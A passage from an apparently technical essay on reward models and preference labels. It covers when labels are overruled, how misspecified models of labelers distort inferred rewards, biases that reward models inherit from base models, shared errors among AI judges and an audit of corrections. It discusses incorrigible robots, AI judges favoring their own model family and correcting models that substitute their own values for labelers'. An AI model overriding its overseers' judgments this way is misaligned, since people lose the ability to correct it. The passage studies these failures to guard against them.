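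For a reward model, this means including caution as a possible value before treating the choice of B as an error. If caution turns out not to matter, the extra feature will have used some labels unnecessarily. Even with the feature, the labels alone can't establish whether the 0.8 reflects a value or a bias, but including it at least prompts someone to consider the question.

### Detecting a missing feature

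Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, and after each one it looks for feature weights that would make that single order the best choice. If it often finds none, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it keeps obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

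The test doesn't carry over directly to pairs. If a third answer, C, has a quality of 0.4 and no caution, then no weight on quality, positive or negative, makes B the best of the three, so a labeler who picks B shows that the model is missing something. With only A and B to choose from, a negative weight on quality explains the choice, and some weighting can explain the choice in any single pair whose answers differ. To apply the test, a developer would have to collect rankings of three or more answers, or check whether one set of weights can explain many pairs at once.

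Even a suitable test can fail to reveal a flaw in how the system represents the choices. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a person who always takes the better of two actions, and a robot that can't tell the two apart. The robot predicts the person perfectly throughout the trial and then takes the worse action forever. A reward model could fail the same way if its features didn't distinguish a useful warning from a stock disclaimer. It would correctly predict that labelers choose answers with warnings, and then reward disclaimers. More generally, Carey argues that the guarantee against a negative advantage holds only if the robot's conclusions about the person's values are correct, and that a programming error is enough to violate that condition.

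*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that lets a robot learn little or nothing from human input that no goal it knows can explain. Most methods find the known goal that best explains what a person did. This one also estimates how well that goal fits. In one example, a person keeps pushing a robot arm to make it hold a cup upright, but the only feature the robot can represent is the cup's distance from the table. A standard method adjusts the distance and the arm starts to oscillate, while the new method leaves the goal mostly unchanged.

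In a test of the idea, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. When they steered it away from a laptop, which was among the robot's features, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right goal. When they steered it away from their own bodies, which were not among its features, the robot had low confidence in every goal. From a different starting position, however, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the goal was to avoid the laptop.

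Correlated features are a serious problem for preference labels, because cautious answers tend to be longer. If B is also the longer answer and the reward model measures only quality and length, a weight of 0.8 on length will fit the labels perfectly. No test of fit will then detect that caution is missing from the model, and correcting for length will remove the reward for it.

### How errors in the model of the person reach the reward

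No model of labelers' errors will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small mistake in the model causes only a small error in the reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small mistake can cause a large error in the reward, but that under some assumptions the error stays small.

The discouraging theorem covers tasks with a continuous range of actions. For any set of observed actions, and any limit on how far a person may depart from the assumed model, there is a person within that limit for whom the inferred reward is so wrong that its squared error exceeds half of the largest possible value. Hong and colleagues construct this person to be unusually attracted to the observed actions and almost no others. Real people are unlikely to be biased toward exactly the actions in the dataset.

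The encouraging theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the log-probability of each action curves downward, by at least an amount c, as the reward parameters vary. Roughly, once a higher reward for chocolate has made someone prefer it to vanilla, a still higher reward can't change their mind back. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL(person ‖ assumed model),

where the divergence is an average over the situations the person encounters. A better model of the person therefore guarantees a lower ceiling on the error.

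A low error bound can still allow a reward model to learn all of a bias. In the length example, if the whole 60% preference is bias but the developer assumes there is none, the KL divergence is only 0.02. With c at about 0.21, the theorem allows an error of up to 0.43 in the value of length. Learning the entire bias as a value produces an error of 0.41, so the guarantee still holds.

Hong and colleagues' experiments support the encouraging theorem. They simulated people who underestimated random slips on a grid, cared too much about the near future, misjudged the physics of a lunar-landing game or were still learning to play it. They also collected games from ten real players, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. In every case, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the assumed model of the person approached their real behavior. But the system had to infer only a single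 number in each experiment, such as the position of the landing pad, and what that number described was specified in advance. None of the experiments tested what happens when the system's model leaves out something the person values, such as caution.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank behaviors in opposite orders. Using a distance based on rankings, they prove that the standard models of human behavior guarantee almost nothing about the inferred reward once the observed behavior differs slightly from what the model predicts. If the model is slightly wrong about how heavily the person discounts the future, or about the effects of actions, the inferred reward can be nearly unrelated to the true one.

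These last two results apply to tasks with many steps. Someone comparing two finished answers doesn't have to discount the future or predict what happens next, so the worst of these results may not apply to ordinary preference labels. They are more relevant when labelers judge an AI agent's unfinished work, as in the driving experiment by Dandekar and colleagues, where people's beliefs about the car affected their choices. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) is closer to ordinary labels. It analyzes the Bradley–Terry model when the learner has mistaken beliefs about the situation. Those beliefs add a term to the reward error, separate from the error due to having few labels.

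### Which mistakes do the least harm

Misjudging how random people's choices are is fairly harmless. Milli and colleagues, like Skalse and Abate, find that it changes the scale of the inferred rewards but not their ranking. For a reward model, the scale still matters during policy training, because doubling every score gap has the same effect as halving τ. Milli and colleagues' result also requires the robot to infer rewards from the human's orders alone. If the robot combines those orders with prior beliefs, the assumed randomness determines which has more influence.

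When inferring people's goals from their behavior, mistaking a systematic bias for randomness can do far more harm than the bias itself. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. Treating them all as merely noisy worked so badly that ignoring their behavior and keeping the prior beliefs could be better. When the inference modeled the irrationality correctly, some irrational people revealed more about their goals than rational ones. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever speed they preferred, so their driving revealed almost nothing about that preference. Drivers who planned three steps ahead revealed more, because they left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

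In many cases, assuming the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength still gave better inferences than assuming noise. A length correction can also help without being exact. If labelers have a length bias of 0.41, subtracting any amount between 0 and 0.82 brings the reward closer to the truth, but if the 0.41 reflects how much they actually value length, subtracting any amount makes the reward less accurate.

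Chan and colleagues favor modeling people's biases, while Milli and colleagues favor obedience. The recommendations are compatible because the studies tested different errors. Chan and colleagues' simulations gave the system a complete list of what the person might value, and only its model of how the person chooses was wrong. Milli and colleagues' robots failed when the list was incomplete. A developer with good reason to think the list is complete can correct a known bias using an approximate model of it, but a developer without that assurance should be slower to correct.

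Simple assumptions about people are also safer than elaborate ones. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a robot that takes people's actions at face value with one that assumes they are trying to teach it. It proves that taking a teacher at face value is never worse than mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher. In data from 60 people, the face-value robot did at least as well even when people were trying to teach. The paper also constructs an example in which the model that better predicts people's behavior is worse at inferring their goals. That model makes the observed behavior four times as likely as the other model does, but gives the true goals a probability of 12.5%, compared with the other model's 14.8%. This is another reason not to choose an error model by how well it predicts labels.

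Another source of error is a wrong assumption about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes they saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging. In simulations, the average loss was close to zero when the best option was both available to the person and among those the robot assumed. Assuming too many options was slightly better than knowing the truth, by 0.04 on average, and assuming too few was worse by the same amount. The average loss rose to 2.06 when the best option wasn't available to the person and the person's actual options and the robot's assumed ones each included some that the other didn't. The person's choice could then be the worst of the options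 the robot assumed, so the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted.

Labelers may not have read both answers to the end, so a preference label may not be a comparison of the full answers. If they judged only the openings, a developer who assumes they read everything may conclude that they disliked an excellent ending.

| Mistake about the person | Typical effect |
|---|---|
| Wrong amount of randomness | The order of the scores stays the same |
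| Irrelevant extra features | Slower learning and more deference |
| Too many assumed options, with the best one available to both | Close to none on average |
| Right kind of bias, wrong strength | Often better than assuming noise |
| Systematic bias treated as noise | Can be worse than learning nothing |
| Missing feature | Can be worse than always obeying |
| Partly wrong options, with the best one unavailable to the person | Can teach the opposite of the truth |

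### A decision procedure for preference labels

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience while their models of people are unreliable. The procedure below extrapolates from that advice to labels. The studies behind it concern robots and mostly simulated people, and nobody has tested the procedure on a reward model.

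Let q be the probability that a label is wrong, L the cost of training on a wrong label, and C the cost of overruling a right one. A developer can also abstain, by removing the label or sending it for review, at a cost of a. The expected costs are

defer: q × L

overrule: (1 − q) × C

abstain: a.

If the reward model can't abstain, overruling is better than deferring when q is above C / (C + L). The table shows this threshold and how many randomly chosen corrections in a row a trusted judge would have to confirm for 95% confidence that q is above it.

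| Cost of a wrong correction, compared with a wrong label | Overrule when q is above | Confirmations in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 5 |
| 3 times | 75% | 11 |
| 9 times | 90% | 29 |
| 19 times | 95% | 59 |

A single failed check raises the 29 confirmations to 45 out of 46.

A wrong correction often does more harm than a wrong label. Other labelers can outvote one person's mistake, but a faulty correction rule repeats its mistake on every similar pair. The corrected labels then agree with the rule, so they can't reveal the mistake. The difference in harm is smaller if the labelers' error is systematic.

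If abstaining does little harm, it is the best choice over a wide range of q. With L = 1, C = 3 and a = 0.3, the developer should defer when q is below 30%, overrule when it is above 90%, and abstain in between. Removing labels in bulk can skew the data, but in most of the PrefCleanBench comparisons it did less harm than reversing them.

For a group of labels that look wrong in the same way, the steps are:

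1. **Look for a value that would explain the choices.** The developer reads some of the disputed pairs and the labelers' reasons, if they gave any. If the reasons mention something the error model doesn't measure, such as a warning about side effects, the developer adds it as a feature and fits the model again. Until then, the labels stand.
2. **Estimate q from outside the reward model.** A trusted judge, or the original labelers with more information, reviews a random sample of the proposed corrections. The reward model's own confidence isn't a substitute, because a missing feature doesn't lower it.
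3. **Allow for an incomplete error model.** Suppose 95% of the labels are wrong if the model is complete, but there is a 20% chance that it omits something labelers value, in which case only 30% are. Then q is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30%, or 82%. With the costs above, the developer should now abstain instead of overruling.
4. **Ask whether a mistake could be found and undone.** A developer who stores the original labels, records each correction separately and plans a later check can accept a lower threshold, because a wrong correction will do less damage. Once users depend on the trained policy, reversal is slower and C is higher.
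5. **Compare the three costs and act.** If the evidence supports a bias but not its exact size, a small correction is safer than a large one.

A label that favors the "Jacob Zuma" answer passes every step, because anyone can check the fact. A label that favors the cautious medical answer fails the first step, so the developer should defer to the labelers. The 60% preference for longer answers falls between these two cases, so the developer should subtract only as much of it as a review of a random sample supports.

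Deference is the wrong default when a bad label could do great harm. If a labeler prefers an answer that may recommend a dangerous dose of a drug, training on that label when it is wrong could do nine times as much harm as overruling it when it is right. The threshold for overruling then falls to a 10% chance that the label is wrong, and a pharmacist's review is worth paying for even below that.

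## Checking whether the reward model has substituted its own values

When a developer overrules a label, the new ranking may be based on a fact or a better-informed person's judgment, but it may also reflect a preference that the correcting model had before it was trained on any labels. Reward models start from base models trained on far more text than labelers ever judge, and some of the base model's preferences remain after training on labels. The developer therefore has to check whose values have replaced the labelers'.

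### Values inherited from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored single words as answers to 54 variations on questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the variations asked for the worst thing instead. The researchers compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with agency, meaning individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and with communion, meaning relationships (love, family, friendship).

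Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, so the scores seem to reflect approval and not just how common the words are. The effect was medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the gap between two averages in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43. The preference is relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

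A second word list, covering moral concerns, gave less clear results. For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed when the question was about the worst thing.

To find the source, Christian and colleagues looked at the language models underneath. A small Llama model and a small Gemma model differed in the same way in how probable they made agency and communion words, both after instruction training and in their original pretrained versions. The researchers also rearranged the formula for the best policy to get the reward that would turn one language model into another. If an answer has probability p under Gemma and q under Llama, that reward is proportional to ln(q/p), plus a constant for each prompt. They weighted it to ignore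 words that neither model would use:

½(p + q) × ln(q/p).

"Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model. The gap mostly grew with model size, so a larger base model is unlikely to remove it.

### How much preference data reduces the difference

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference was largest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,600 training steps, and then stopped narrowing. In other runs, they used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, and the difference was smaller with more data.

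| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Difference after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | Narrower, but still present |
| Llama and Gemma | About 100,000 or more | Apparently enough to mitigate it |
| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 | Still present |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by another team | Over 630,000 | Still large |

The figure of 100,000 is a rough guide for two small models and two kinds of words. The researchers froze the base model's weights and trained a small set of added ones, and full training might change more. The other team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, so it may preserve the model's leanings too. The Qwen result is harder to explain by the training method, because Qwen was trained the same way as the others. Its preference for communion was even stronger than Gemma's and didn't weaken at all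 on the 77,000 pairs.

Two reward models can converge without learning what labelers want, because both may have learned the same mistake from the labels.

### What one-word answers can show

With one-word answers, researchers can score every candidate without worrying about length or formatting. But labelers rarely compare one-word answers to questions about the greatest thing in the world, so the test mostly measures how a reward model behaves where its labels give little guidance. A model that scores "Freedom" above "Love" might still agree with labelers about which of two full answers is better for someone deciding whether to move away from their parents. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, still far shorter than ordinary replies.

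A model's answers on a short test of values can fail to predict its decisions. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave language models a Swiss political questionnaire and found the usual left-of-center answers. When nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referenda, their questionnaire answers didn't predict their votes. Two of them voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative.

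The wording of a prompt can also change how a reward model scores answers. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested whether reward models score morally acceptable actions above unacceptable ones. One model did so in 39% of pairs when the prompt was a generic question and in over 99% when the prompt explained the task.

A one-word test is therefore an easy way to find a leaning worth investigating. To learn whether the leaning affects real answers, the developer should have the reward model score pairs of full answers that are equally good but emphasize different values.

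### What decides when a label is overruled

A slight bias in the correcting model can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose 1,000 labels compare career advice that stresses independence with equally good advice that stresses family, and labelers split evenly. A correcting model that leans toward independence flags 100 of the 500 labels that favor family, but only 25 of the 500 that favor independence. The last column assumes that the reference model gives each kind of advice half the time and that τ is 0.2.

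| Treatment of flagged labels | Labels for independence | Labels for family | Policy's answers that stress independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Remove | 475 | 400 | 70% |
| Reverse | 575 | 425 | 82% |

In the training runs by Christian and colleagues, the labels narrowed the difference between base models. A correcting model with the leaning in this example removes more of the labels that would have counteracted that leaning. If the policy comes from the same base model, the reference model has the leaning too, and the KL penalty helps preserve it.

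### Political, cultural and stylistic leanings

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that several open reward models scored left-leaning statements above matching right-leaning ones. The same was true in 11 of 12 cases when the researchers trained reward models on truthfulness data, even after excluding explicitly political items. A correction aimed only at factual errors could therefore still shift a reward model's politics.

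In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven reward models with American survey answers and got a different result. The models best matched people from the South and people with less formal education. Both studies tested UltraRM, so the choice of test seems to matter as much as the choice of model. Prompting the seven models to favor a particular group didn't remove their biases. They also ranked demographic groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, so a committee of such models would tend to favor the same groups.

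An overall bias score can hide biases in opposite directions. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that leading reward models avoided stereotypes about race and religion but favored stereotypes about gender and profession, so the overall score was near zero. Models with higher RewardBench scores tended to show less racial stereotyping but not less gender stereotyping.

The language of the prompt may also matter. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), a Qwen-based reward model was most consistent when prompted in Chinese, while Llama- and Gemma-based ones were most consistent in English. The researchers suspect this reflects the languages in the pretraining data.

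AI judges also favor answers from their own model family. A judge may often pick its own family's answers because they are better, so *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Each of four families got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others. Controlling for blind human verdicts on quality didn't reduce the effect, but controlling for how predictable the text was to each judge reduced it by 61%.

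Familiar wording may thus explain much of the preference. Consistent with this, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had models judge sets of story constraints, which carry no writing style. The models didn't favor their own selections without labels showing who had made them, but they did favor selections labeled as their own, whether or not the label was true.

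### Errors that judges share

Adding judges helps only as far as their errors differ. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, which makes them worth 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, but the result was similar on preference pairs from RewardBench. Weighting the judges by Dawid and Skene's method recovered little of the lost accuracy.

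In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two of the 71 models they tested both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, so using better models doesn't solve the problem.

Mixing model families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two judges both accept a false claim as

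p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims. In one of their tests, ρ averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If each judge accepts 10% of false claims, the two together accept 4.2% in the first case and 3.3% in the second, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

Gorbett and colleagues ask judges about a claim and its opposite, which can reveal some shared errors even when the right answers are unknown. If two judges accept both "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", each judge has made a mistake. But like the earlier tests of labelers' consistency, this test can't reveal a shared taste.

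### The circular test

Developers often test a correction by having another reward model or language model judge the result. If that judge shares the correcting model's preferences, the corrected data will score well whether or not the corrections were right.

Suppose a correction reverses 1,000 labels, of which 600 were mistakes and 400 were sound. A judge that is right 80% of the time on both kinds would approve 480 of the good reversals and 80 of the bad ones, or 56% in total. A judge that shares the correcting model's preferences might still approve 480 of the good reversals but also 300 of the bad ones, or 78% in total. The same correction would then look much better.

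*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the effect with 60 document search systems. An AI judge and human judges disagreed about which system was better in 8% of pairs. After each system's results were reordered using the AI judge's own ratings, the disagreement rose to 18%. Twelve systems then scored above 0.95 out of 1 according to the AI judge, but only 0.68 to 0.72 according to people.

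The reordering had improved the results by human standards. An AI's correction can therefore help even when the AI's own evaluation of it is almost useless. The same caution applies to PrefCleanBench because it also relied on a reward model's scores.

Using a related model as the judge only partly solves this. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), judges favored models trained on text from another model in the judge's own series by 8.9%, and models trained on text from a different series in the same family by 2.8%.

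### Evidence that doesn't depend on the correcting model

Independent evidence comes from a source the correcting model couldn't influence, such as a program's output, a reference document, or people who judge both answers without seeing the model's verdict. Approval from someone who only reviews the model's verdicts is weak evidence, for the reasons given in the discussion of AI help for adjudicators.

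Model-made labels sometimes pass an independent check. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), four people judged 250 pairs of answers from policies trained on relabeled and original data. They favored the same policy as the AI judge in all six comparisons. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) reports that an evaluation was resistant to circularity when it used a different model family and tied its judgments to source documents.

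Small human checks can also seem more reassuring than they are. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) tested whether AI judges of grammar corrections favored whole-sentence rewrites too much. People preferred the rewrite in 83.3% of cases and the AI judges in 66.7%, so the researchers concluded that the judges didn't. But the judges may have favored rewrites too little, and the percentages seem to come from only 12 pairs.

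### The audit of overruled labels

The audit below combines these findings. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

The developer first repeats the correction with different base models and keeps everything else the same. Suppose a Llama-based model and a Gemma-based model each overrule 1,000 labels, and 700 of these are the same. The other 300 that each model overrules depend on the choice of base model, so those original labels should stand unless a person confirms the change. The 700 still need checking, because both models may share a mistake. The developer should also train reward models from both bases, once on the original labels and once on the corrected ones. If the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models differ more when trained on the corrected labels, the correction has probably removed labels that were counteracting leanings inherited from the base models.

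Next, the developer breaks down the overruled labels by topic, direction and group of labelers. Balanced totals can hide strong leanings in opposite directions on different topics. For example, 200 reversals might favor more cautious answers and 200 less cautious ones, with 180 of the first 200 about medicine and 180 of the second 200 about politics. To interpret differences between groups of labelers, the developer compares their accuracy on factual items with known answers. If the correction overrules 12% of one group's labels and 4% of everyone else's, but both are equally accurate on those items, it is probably treating a minority view as unreliability.

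Another check is to ask labelers and the correcting model to compare answers on individual qualities, such as detail or caution. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, did this with 21 AI judges. In the main analysis, when two judges chose different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time about which answer had more of a given quality. Seven people showed a similar pattern on a small set of cases. If the correcting model and the labelers agree about the qualities but choose different answers, they are weighing those qualities differently, and overruling the labelers substitutes the model's values for theirs. Agreement about factual accuracy was only 64.2%, but outside evidence can show who is right about that.

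The third check is to show labelers a random sample of their overruled choices, with the reasons for each change, and count how many changes they accept. Because people tend to go along with a confident explanation, the sample should include some changes that the developer knows to be right and some that are wrong. Suppose labelers accept 90% of the right ones, 30% of the wrong ones and 78% of the real corrections. The estimated share of real corrections that are sound is

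(78 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 80%.

On matters of taste, no change is known to be right, so the developer can instead give a random half of the labelers an argument for changing their choice and the other half an equally good argument for keeping it. If each half mostly follows the argument it was given, acceptance reflects the arguments more than the labelers' values. Each topic and group also needs enough labels. An acceptance rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points with 200 labels, and about 18 with 20.

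Where a score depends on checkable facts, the developer then compares the corrected score with them, for example by running the code or checking the cited source. The correcting model shouldn't select the items, since it would tend to pick those it finds easy. Good results support only the factual corrections.

Finally, the developer keeps a record that can be used to undo the correction. Besides what an adjudication record contains, it must include the version and base model of whatever made each change. It must also cover later data, because if a policy trained on corrected labels writes answers for the next round of labeling, restoring the old labels won't remove the correction's influence on those answers.

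### What should stop a correction

If labelers understand the reasons for a correction but still stand by their choices on a question of taste, the developer should stop making that correction. If the developer thinks a wrong correction does three times as much harm as a wrong label, the earlier threshold requires at least 75% of corrections to be right. Each topic, direction of correction and group of labelers should meet this threshold separately, because a good average can hide a group whose views have been overridden. If any of them falls short, or if the correction favors one value with a Llama-based model and the opposite value with a Gemma-based one, the developer should restore the original labels and retrain, even if an AI judge gives the corrected model a better score.

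Evidence settles factual disputes, whether or not the labelers agree. If they still prefer the answer that names Jacob Zuma after seeing the public record, the correction should stay.

Deferring to labelers isn't neutral either, because it rewards the values of the people the developer hired, as shaped by the instructions they received. A developer therefore can't avoid responsibility by leaving the labels alone. If all the labelers come from one country and the policy will advise people in another about family obligations, the labelers' agreement is weak evidence of what those users want.

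But if the labelers are too narrow a group, the developer can hire other people or change the instructions. The developer can also say who the labelers were, ask them why they chose as they did, and let others object. Nobody chose a base model's leaning toward agency or communion as a standard for judging answers, and the developer can't change it through discussion. Because many reward models start from the same few base models, those models' leanings can also spread across products whose developers hired very different labelers.
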